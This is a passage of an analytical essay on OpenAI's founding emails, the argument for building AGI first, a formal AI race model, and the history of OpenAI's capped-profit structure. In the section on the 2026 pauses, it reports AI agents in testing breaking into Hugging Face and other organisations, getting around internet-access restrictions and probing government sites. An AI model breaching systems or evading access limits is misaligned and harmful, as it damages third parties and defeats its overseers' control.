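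By 25 May Altman had a different proposal. In an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI at YC, which he thought could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up-like pay.

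Altman didn't explain in the email why Google would be a worse builder than YC. But Musk thought a victory by Google's laboratory DeepMind would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. In another early email, which Tech Emails lists among the lawsuit's exhibits, Altman said the mission would be to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals.

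The public version was milder. On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would advance digital intelligence in whatever way was most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money. It wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and as widely distributed as possible. It warned of the damage that human-level AI might do to society "if built or used incorrectly", rather than of extinction. It also said that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that put everyone's interests above its own, but it didn't mention Google or finishing first.

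Altman later described the pitch to recruits as "just come build AGI". That pitch would appeal just as much to an engineer who had never worried about the danger, though a recruiting line doesn't have to explain an organisation's purpose.

### Who would control it

OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, and the company expected to spend only a tiny part of it in the first few years. By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, its research director, was telling Musk that AGI might need up to $10 billion of hardware. His email is among those in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI chose which emails to include, but they are unflattering to several people on its own side.

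Sutskever wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI was created. He also expected robotics to be completely solved within three years, so some of the urgency rested on timelines that proved much too short.

The founders agreed that they needed a company to raise this money, but couldn't agree on who should run it. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the job of chief executive and absolute control. Musk asked for less in an email of September 2017. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, and he wanted to end up with about a quarter of the influence.

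On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded Musk that he was worried Demis Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and said they were worried too. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years drive their own decisions.

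Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

This exchange is the best evidence that the founders took the argument about power seriously, because they applied it to a partner whose money they badly wanted. It also shows a problem with the original case against Google. If the danger is that one person ends up controlling AGI, starting a new laboratory with good intentions doesn't remove it, because somebody has to control that laboratory too.

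By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without drastic action. Brockman replied that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should make clear it wouldn't destroy the world in a race to the finish. He made this point under the heading of the moral high ground, which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. Safety was a goal for him, and he also saw that it could win support.

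### The promise to step aside

OpenAI turned Brockman's point into a commitment in its 2018 Charter. It said it worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build a safe and beneficial AGI.

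This clause restricts the build-first claim because it makes the outcome more important than who achieves it. But the Charter let OpenAI decide which rivals were value-aligned and how close they were to building AGI, and named no outsider who could overrule it. The clause therefore required nothing of OpenAI when it distrusted a rival. Google's laboratory was the obvious example of such a rival in 2018, since OpenAI's founders had just written that the laboratory's leader might create a dictatorship.

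The Charter also contained a reason to keep building. OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough. The two commitments are compatible as long as no other careful laboratory is about to build AGI first.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omitted the promise to assist. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be right, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could cover more situations than the old clause, since it doesn't depend on a rival being ahead. It is also vaguer, with no trigger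 and no commitment to stop competing. Altman promised there to be open about how and why OpenAI's principles changed, but he didn't mention the missing clause.

By then he had moved away from the idea that the right group should hold the power. He wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Two years earlier, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the road to AGI should be a "giant power struggle", then added that he expected it to be one, which makes the remark sound more like a prediction than a wish.

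### What the lawsuit has settled

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft of "stealing a charity" (International Business Times Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had made a binding agreement to keep the company purely nonprofit, and that advanced AI cost too much to fund through donations (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026).

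Reporting from the trial, Fortune (2026) described Brockman's personal notes as Musk's most damaging exhibit. In September 2017, the month of the letter about dictatorship, Brockman wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and Brockman afterward wrote that Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest with him. The notes give outsiders a reason not to rely on a founder's account of his own motives, though they don't prove that Brockman's fear of a dictatorship was insincere, since a person can want both to prevent one and to become rich.

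On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains that the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found the claims late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

Musk promised to appeal, but while other claims remain open he normally needs a separate final judgment on the ones he lost, and the judge hadn't granted one by mid-August. The open claims concern competition, including whether OpenAI limited its investors' freedom to fund rivals, as alleged. OpenAI has countersued, and on 1 July the judge appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) says she closed the case after the verdict, but Mondaq's more detailed account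 indicates that only the first phase had ended. In a separate antitrust suit in Texas, Musk's companies are due to face OpenAI before a jury on 15 March 2027.

### Anthropic's reasons for joining in

A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers who want to study these problems and methods therefore need the most capable models, and a company that builds them can provide access. OpenAI said much the same in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, reporting that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

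This is a reason to be near the frontier, but not a reason to be first. A laboratory some months behind the leader could still study most of the same problems, and so could outside researchers if the leader gave them access. There is also a serious drawback when a company has to build the models itself, because training a better model for safety research gives competitors a new standard to beat.

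In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck in which Anthropic went further, predicting that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. Investors like to hear that a lead will last, so the deck is weak evidence that it would. But if Anthropic's leaders believed the prediction, they had a strong reason to hurry, and so did any competitor who read it.

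### The premises of the build-first claim

The claim depends on three premises: AGI is coming regardless of what any one group does, the first group to build it will shape the result, and the group making the claim would be a better steward than its rivals. Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage supports only the second.

Altman's May 2015 email is a good test of the first premise. He thought one project could recruit many of the 50 or so people who mattered most. If so few people mattered, their choice of work could change when AGI arrived, even if he was right that nobody could stop AI for ever. Sutskever told Musk in 2016 that the field lacked key ideas and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". A new laboratory that gave those people money and computers would probably bring AGI sooner, leaving less time for work on control.

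The laboratories can answer that staying out would only leave the field to less careful builders. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes this reply with a model of a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a failure hurts everyone. In the model, even a very large possible disaster doesn't make players slow down. A disaster harms a player equally whether that player or a rival causes it, so a larger disaster makes going first and waiting worse by the same amount. Players therefore go first because they fear coming second.

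*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing adds risks for the racer too, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The last point damages the assumption most, because a group that races in response to its rivals may be causing the competition it fears. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

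The history of the companies fits this objection fairly well. Musk helped found OpenAI out of distrust of Google and started xAI after he fell out with OpenAI, while Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company. Some of these companies might have appeared anyway, but a plan to keep AGI out of the wrong hands has ended with several more groups trying to build it. Building the technology first may also help a rival who can take it. In July 2017, Musk warned his colleagues that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

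The second premise depends on how quickly AI improves, as Bostrom argued. In December 2015, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* objected to OpenAI's plan to spread AI as widely as possible. It argued that if progress is slow, sharing AI stops any one owner from gaining too much power. But if a machine goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond a human in weeks, whoever is slightly ahead, or slightly less careful, reaches that level alone, so sharing doesn't produce a balance.

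The Future of Life Institute's reprint of *Should AI Be Open?* includes Altman's answer. He thought a world where many AIs stop the occasional bad actor was far more likely than one with a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, just as most people are good and together can contain the bad ones. *Should AI Be Open?* replied that both sides were talking about who would "use" such a machine as though it were a microwave.

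Altman's answer, wide distribution, works only if progress is fairly slow, and in that case it matters much less who builds AGI first. If progress is fast, being first matters a great deal, but wide distribution offers little protection. OpenAI planned both to hurry and to distribute AI widely. One could defend this as a hedge, since nobody knew how fast progress would be, but the case for hurrying is much weaker if progress is slow enough for the safeguard to work.

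The remaining premise, about stewardship, is the hardest to check from outside. Everyone in these disputes thought that they, or people they trusted, would handle AGI better than somebody else, and they can't all be right. OpenAI responded by building restraints into the organisation, including a nonprofit parent, the Charter and a cap on investors' profits. Such restraints are better evidence than good character because outsiders can see whether a company keeps them. By that standard, dropping the promise to assist from the 2026 principles counts against OpenAI, even if sharing AI widely turns out to be a good substitute.

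### When another competitor makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of this situation, two years before OpenAI existed. It works like this:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
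2. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so taking precautions costs a team some of its speed.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

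Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them face the same choice and settle on the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

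*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and complete enmity, two teams choose *s* = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Adding a third team raises that chance to 67 per cent, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. No team in the model wants a disaster, and each behaves sensibly given what the others do.

If everyone's capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it leads the second team by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety level, and therefore its chance of success, to *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of the value it loses when a rival succeeds instead. The two options are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level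 the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. More teams tend to mean a smaller gap between the best two, and therefore less safety.

The exception comes when teams know only their own capability. A capable team then expects to win and has little reason to take risks, so the danger comes from weak teams. Adding competitors makes it less likely that the winner is weak. This helps only if skill matters much more than cutting corners, which means a high μ. Putting *e* = 0.5 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

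| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Today's laboratories publish test results and hire each other's staff, so they know a lot about their rivals. Their situation is closest to the bottom row of the table, where going from two teams to five increases the danger at either level of μ. The table also shows that knowing more can be dangerous, and Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are always safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities.

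The founders of OpenAI could fairly object that the model gives all teams the same motives, while their case was that they would be more careful than the others. But if the rivals choose *s* = 0.5 and the newcomer insists on *s* = 1, the newcomer wins only if its capability exceeds the best rival's by more than 0.5. Otherwise a less careful team still builds the AI. A responsible entrant therefore needs a large lead as well as good intentions, which may be why Sutskever wanted an overwhelming advantage in hardware.

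The talk of dictatorship also matters in this model, because someone who believes a rival's AGI would be almost as bad as a catastrophe has an enmity, *e*, close to 1, and higher enmity makes every version of the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. The Charter's promise to assist another project would have done some of this by reducing the number of competitors just when the danger was greatest.

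### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI had announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models.

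These pauses give the build-first claim some support. They show that leading companies will sometimes delay their work for safety, where a careless company might have continued. They also show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without permanently falling behind a rival.

On the other hand, the companies were responding to dangers that their own systems had created. OpenAI's founders had wanted to protect the world from someone else's AI, but eleven years later their own AI broke into another company. The pauses also make it harder to argue that nothing can slow development. Two companies pausing for a few weeks is far from a halt, but it shows more control over the pace than Altman's "almost definitely not" suggested.

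Neither company has shown that it would stop while a rival was about to overtake it. Anthropic weakened its position on this in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer promise to pause for lack of safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead. The change follows from the build-first claim, since pausing without a lead would let someone less careful win. It also means that the promise lapses in a close race, when the leader is under the most pressure to cut corners in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

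Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed this problem in September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that step, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Employees also backed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Their support is some evidence of opinion inside the companies, though staff can't commit their employers to slowing down.

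The coordination Amodei asked for would remove much of the reason to build first, because a company has less to fear from slowing down if it trusts its rivals to do the same. So far, the companies have agreed on the step each could take alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

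## The "light cone of all future value" and OpenAI's profit cap

A company that built AGI first would also have to decide who kept the proceeds. OpenAI faced that question in March 2019, before it had anything to sell, when it set up a company to raise money from investors and capped the total they could earn. Altman's remark about capturing the light cone of all future value was part of his case for the cap.

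### What Altman said

Altman introduced the "light cone" remark as "the problem with AGI". If OpenAI succeeded, he said, "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Both sentences appear in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which former OpenAI employees and others addressed to state regulators in 2025. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* describes the remark as a warning, which is the natural reading, though the phrase sounds like a boast on its own.

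Altman seems to have said it in May 2019, on stage with the technology journalist Connie Loizos at the event StrictlyVC, although Not For Private Gain and Obsolete both date it to 2020. The cap already existed on either date, so he was defending a decision OpenAI had made.

Altman objected to one group of investors having the light cone, but not to OpenAI having it. The cap sent any returns above the investors' limit to OpenAI's own nonprofit, so it changed who would receive the captured value without making capture less likely. His remark was also useful for raising money, because investors who heard it learned that he thought a hundredfold return might be far too low a guess, even though OpenAI had no product.

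Loizos also asked how OpenAI planned to make money. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, transcribes Altman's answer from a recording dated 18 May 2019. Altman said that OpenAI had never made any revenue, had no plans to make any and had no idea how it might do so. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman told them it was all right to laugh, but that he actually believed this would happen.

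Altman's answer applied the claim that solving intelligence would solve everything else to OpenAI's own finances. Good expected machines to take over invention, and Altman was prepared to let them devise the business model too. Like DeepMind's slogan, his answer assumed that the machine would do what people asked. It also helps explain the cap. A system that could invent one profitable business on request could presumably invent another, so returns would have no obvious reason to stop at a hundred times the investment.

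In July 2019, two months after the event, OpenAI announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft and said it would license some of its technology to pay for research, rather than wait for the machine. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. By the middle of 2024, according to Merchant, OpenAI's revenue was running at $3.4 billion a year. It came from selling software and access to models, as is normal for a technology company.

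Altman still defends the answer. When an interviewer brought it up in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, apparently in October 2025, he said that OpenAI had several times asked its current model what to do and got an insightful answer that people had missed. He suggested that listeners should perhaps take such statements both seriously and literally. He didn't give an example. Useful advice to managers is much less than he promised in 2019, when he said the machine would find the whole return.

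### How much a light cone holds

Nothing travels faster than light, so an event on Earth today can't affect the Moon for about 1.3 seconds, the nearest star for a little over four years or the Andromeda galaxy for some 2.5 million years. On a diagram with time running upwards and space running across, the places and times that the event can still affect form a cone, called its future light cone. Everything that people on Earth build, own or destroy from now on will be inside it. "All future value" in the light cone is therefore the most that a company on Earth could ever capture.

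Altman's phrase "in the universe" overstates the prize. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing sent from here today will ever reach galaxies more than about 16 or 17 billion light years away. The observable universe extends about 46 billion light years in every direction. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so people can still affect about (16.5/46)³, or between 4 and 5 per cent, of what astronomers can in principle see.

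The speed of light also limits how fast value can grow. The volume a spreading civilisation can reach grows, at most, roughly with the cube of time. An economy that grows by a fixed percentage each year must eventually grow faster than this volume. At 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, output would multiply by 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁶. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and light takes around 100,000 years to cross it. Every atom in the galaxy would have to support more than 10¹⁶ economies the size of today's, well before anyone could reach most of those atoms. David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argue from limits of this kind that the value people's decisions can create must be finite, unless present physics is wrong in some fundamental way.

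The stars and galaxies in the light cone are what Bostrom calls the cosmic endowment. Bostrom estimated how many lives they could support, while Altman spoke of capturing their value, as a company captures a market. No existing law lets a company own a galaxy, and signals from most of the region would take millions of years to reach Earth.

### A hundred times the investment

OpenAI named the new company OpenAI LP and called its structure "capped-profit". According to its announcement, investors and employees would receive returns up to a limit negotiated with each of them in advance. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit, which would also control the company. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, a multiple OpenAI justified by the risks ahead. It expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. OpenAI's aim was for most of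 the value it created, if it succeeded, to benefit everyone, and it described the cap as an important first step.

Suppose an investor puts in *I* dollars with a cap of *m* times, and the stake would pay *R* dollars if there were no cap. The investor receives whichever is smaller, *R* or *m* × *I*, and the nonprofit receives the rest. For $10 million at the first-round multiple, the limit is $1 billion:

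| What the stake would pay without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $999 billion |

Very few start-up investments return a hundred times the money. If OpenAI had become merely a successful software company, first-round investors would have kept their whole return, with none of it going to the nonprofit. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, which is consistent with Altman's explanation of its purpose.

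The total limit on investors' returns depends on how much OpenAI raises. In October 2019 Altman told a conference that the company would need more than any nonprofit had ever raised, and Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called Microsoft's billion "petty cash" by comparison. In an invented example with three rounds of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, a cap of 100 times for every investor would let investors take $1.11 trillion before the nonprofit received anything above the caps. With multiples of 100, 20 and 6, the total would be $90 billion. Most of the protection for the nonprofit therefore came from the lower multiples in later rounds, which OpenAI said it expected but did not promise.

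Investors also faced restrictions besides the capped multiple. Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI, but under the original structure AGI would belong to the nonprofit, so it mattered a great deal who decided that a system counted as AGI. Obsolete reports that OpenAI promised in 2019 that investors and employees would sign contracts putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI's investment documents warned that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one.

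Those documents added that it might be difficult to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. Altman raised the same doubt in 2023, according to *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT ‘breaks capitalism’* (Bove, 2023). The headline mentions ChatGPT, but Altman was speaking about AGI.

If AGI broke capitalism, a billion dollars might buy very little, and the cap would limit something that no longer mattered. Like a shareholder's right to profits, a cap also relies on courts that the company can't ignore. It works best when a company is valuable enough to reach the limit but money and contracts still function as usual. Those conditions would be long gone if a company had captured the light cone.

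### The cap and the Windfall Clause

OpenAI's cap resembles the ceiling on shareholders' profits that Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence*. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, working with Bostrom's former institute at Oxford, developed this idea into a detailed proposal called the Windfall Clause. Under it, AI companies would make a binding promise to give away a share of their profits if those profits reached an extreme level relative to world economic output.

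OpenAI's cap took effect much earlier. It limited each investor's return relative to their stake, so a small stake could reach its limit while OpenAI was still an ordinary large company. Bostrom's example of a trillion dollars in annual profit is close to 1 per cent of world output today, and no company has come near it. Someone worried only about a company dominating the economy would prefer the Windfall Clause, because it does nothing until that begins to happen. OpenAI's cap would have shared more of the gains from lesser successes, but it also gave investors a reason to oppose it much sooner.

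A company can draft a windfall clause that gives away only part of each extra dollar of profit, so its shareholders still gain when profits rise. Under OpenAI's cap, an investor who had reached the limit gained nothing from further growth. The excess went to a nonprofit run by OpenAI's own board, so the public had to trust that board to distribute it well. The Windfall Clause is less specific about who distributes the money.

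Competition is a problem for both the Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap. O'Keefe and colleagues intended several companies to sign the clause, so that none would lose investors to the others by signing. OpenAI adopted its cap alone, so an investor who disliked it could buy uncapped shares in a rival.

A company gives up very little when it makes a promise about a remote event. In 2019 OpenAI had no revenue, and an investor could reasonably treat a hundredfold limit as no limit. A company that signed a windfall clause today would also give up very little. It starts to give something up when it becomes valuable, and by then it has more powerful investors who would like to change the terms. OpenAI's cap, which lasted about six and a half years, is the closest thing to a real test of such a promise.

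### When the limit came within reach

By one estimate, OpenAI was worth about $3 billion in 2019. By March 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, 284 times as much. On those figures, a $10 million stake from 2019 would have grown to $2.84 billion if OpenAI had issued no new shares. Under the original terms, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $1.84 billion.

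But OpenAI did issue new shares, which left earlier investors with a smaller fraction of the company. If an investor's fraction had halved since 2019, the stake would be worth $1.42 billion, still above the limit. The fraction would have had to fall to about 35 per cent of its original size (100 divided by 284) for the return to stay within the cap, which is possible given how much money OpenAI has raised. Celebrity Net Worth's *Why Does Everyone EXCEPT Sam Altman Own Equity In OpenAI?*, using a leaked list of shareholders, puts the stake of the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm at $1.3 billion on $30 million invested. That is 43 times the money, well short of 100, but the firm may have invested later and on different terms, and the outlet isn't a strong source for company finances. The valuations suggest, but don't prove, that the earliest investors were near or past their limit.

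If the cap was meant to stop investors from keeping everything, it had to be low enough to apply at some point. This makes it strange to complain, as some people do, that a hundredfold cap was always too low. The earliest investors also had little reason to complain, since they would have made a hundred times their money by the time they reached the limit.

The cap was a more serious obstacle for the next investors. Before dilution, someone who buys into a company worth $500 billion, with returns capped at three times the investment, gains nothing from growth beyond $1.5 trillion and could still lose everything if the company fails. An investor who sees a small chance of the company reaching $10 trillion, and a large chance of it disappointing, may invest only if there is no cap. OpenAI needed a great many such investors because its plans for data centres had grown enormously since 2019.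 It also told California's attorney general that the nonprofit's oversight had deterred some of them.

In a May 2025 letter to staff, Altman gave another reason for replacing the capped structure with a normal one with ordinary shares. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many good AGI companies.

In 2019 Altman had worried that a single company might capture everything, but he now expected several companies to share the field. If a single winner has become unlikely, though, a promise about what that winner would owe is also unlikely to cost OpenAI's investors much. OpenAI could have raised the cap instead of dropping it. With a cap of a million times the investment, a $10 million stake could have returned up to $10 trillion, which should be enough for any investor. If OpenAI did capture the light cone, nearly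 all the value would still have gone to the nonprofit.

A practical reply is that different caps for different investors make shares hard to trade. Fortune (2025) noted that the restructuring would make it easier to raise money and could prepare the way for a public share offering. This is a good argument against dozens of separately negotiated caps, but a weaker one against a single, very high cap on every share, which buyers on a stock exchange could price without much trouble.

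Altman also seems to have kept thinking on the scale that once made the cap seem necessary. Around the time of his letter, OpenAI hired Fidji Simo to run much of its business, which gave him more time to work on superintelligence. In The Information's *Altman On Dyson Spheres, Colonizing the ‘Light Cone’*, an unnamed person who had heard him speak about his ambitions said he had even discussed colonising the light cone. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and a person can hope humanity will settle the galaxies without wanting a company to own them. If the report is right, Altman still thought the stakes were as large as before, but no longer thought a single company was likely to win them all.

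### What the critics wanted to keep

OpenAI is incorporated as a nonprofit in Delaware and operates in California. Fortune explained that the attorneys general of both states had to approve the change to its structure, because they make sure that charities use their assets for their stated purpose. A coalition of Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups asked California to stop the change, mainly out of concern that the nonprofit wouldn't receive fair market value for whatever it gave up.

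Not For Private Gain argued that price was the wrong thing to focus on. Its letter listed safeguards that OpenAI's original proposal would remove or put in doubt, and The Decoder reproduced the list. They included the cap on investors' profits, although its removal was then only a rumour. They also included the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI that OpenAI built and a legal duty on OpenAI's leaders to advance its charitable purpose, which the attorneys general could enforce. A large payment could compensate the nonprofit for lost profits, but not for losing the power to decide what happens to AGI, if the nonprofit existed to make that decision in the public's interest.

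The two groups were partly concerned with different risks. If OpenAI becomes a very valuable but normal company, fair payment is most of what the public can ask for, and the nonprofit can spend the money on good causes. If OpenAI builds something that reshapes the world, control matters far more than any amount of money. Altman's light-cone remark describes the second case, and on that view Not For Private Gain had the better argument.

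OpenAI partly gave way in May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the company, but it went ahead with ordinary shares. Under the new plan, the nonprofit could still remove the company's directors, though it lost direct ownership and day-to-day control. The company would be a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Critics saw this as a loss because OpenAI had told investors that its mission took precedence over profit.

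### A fixed share in place of the excess

OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025. It announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the new company, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. A few days later, Fortune reported, Musk accused Altman of stealing a nonprofit. Altman replied that he had helped turn OpenAI, which Musk had given up on, into what should be the largest nonprofit in history.

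Altman's reply was fair but incomplete. The Foundation's shares were worth $130 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, but the change had replaced the nonprofit's right to everything above the profit caps with a fixed share of the whole company. Which is worth more depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes.

Let *V* be the value of the company and *C* the most that investors and employees could take under their caps. The old arrangement gave the nonprofit *V* − *C*, or nothing if *C* was larger. The new one gives it 0.26*V*. These amounts are equal when *V* = *C*/0.74, and above that point the nonprofit would have done better with the caps. OpenAI has not published *C*, so the table uses two guesses. It treats the company's whole value as money to be divided at once and ignores later share issues, which reduce the nonprofit's percentage.

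| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit under caps, if *C* = $250 billion | Nonprofit under caps, if *C* = $1 trillion | Nonprofit with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $250 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $852 billion | $602 billion | nothing | $222 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99.75 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

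At today's values, the exchange could have been a good or a very bad deal for the nonprofit, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing *C*. The guess about *C* hardly matters at the bottom of the table. As OpenAI becomes more valuable, the nonprofit's share under the old arrangement would have approached 100%, while its share under the new one never rises much above a quarter.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This preserves some of the idea behind the cap, because the nonprofit's portion grows if the company does extraordinarily well. But the warrant would have to cover a very large number of shares to come close to the old entitlement, and 15 years is a long wait for people who expect AGI much sooner.

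The removal of the caps also affected people inside OpenAI. OpenAI said in 2019 that employees' returns would also be limited, but a cap set as a multiple of investment can't apply to someone who invested nothing, so any limit on employees must have taken another form. At the Musk trial in May 2026, Brockman testified that he held a stake worth about $30 billion and had paid nothing for it. In 2017 he had asked in his notes what would take him to $1 billion. Celebrity Net Worth puts Ilya Sutskever's stake at $30 billion to $35 billion, and the combined holdings of current and former employees at roughly $165 billion, about 19 per cent of the company. The leaked list gives Altman's holding as "TBD".

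Altman has no shares in OpenAI, and as long as that is true, it is harder to read the end of the profit cap as a plan to enrich himself. Ending the cap did benefit colleagues and investors whose support he needed, so the change is weak evidence about his motives either way.

OpenAI has since repeated the view that justified the change. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a blog post by Altman and Brockman on 30 November 2026, said it backed a competitive ecosystem rather than a race with a single winner. But OpenAI alone can't ensure that AI develops that way. If it became the single winner, investors and employees would now be entitled to most of the proceeds, subject to the terms of the Foundation's warrant. In 2019 Altman thought it necessary to rule out a very similar outcome.

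## Whether one company could capture the value

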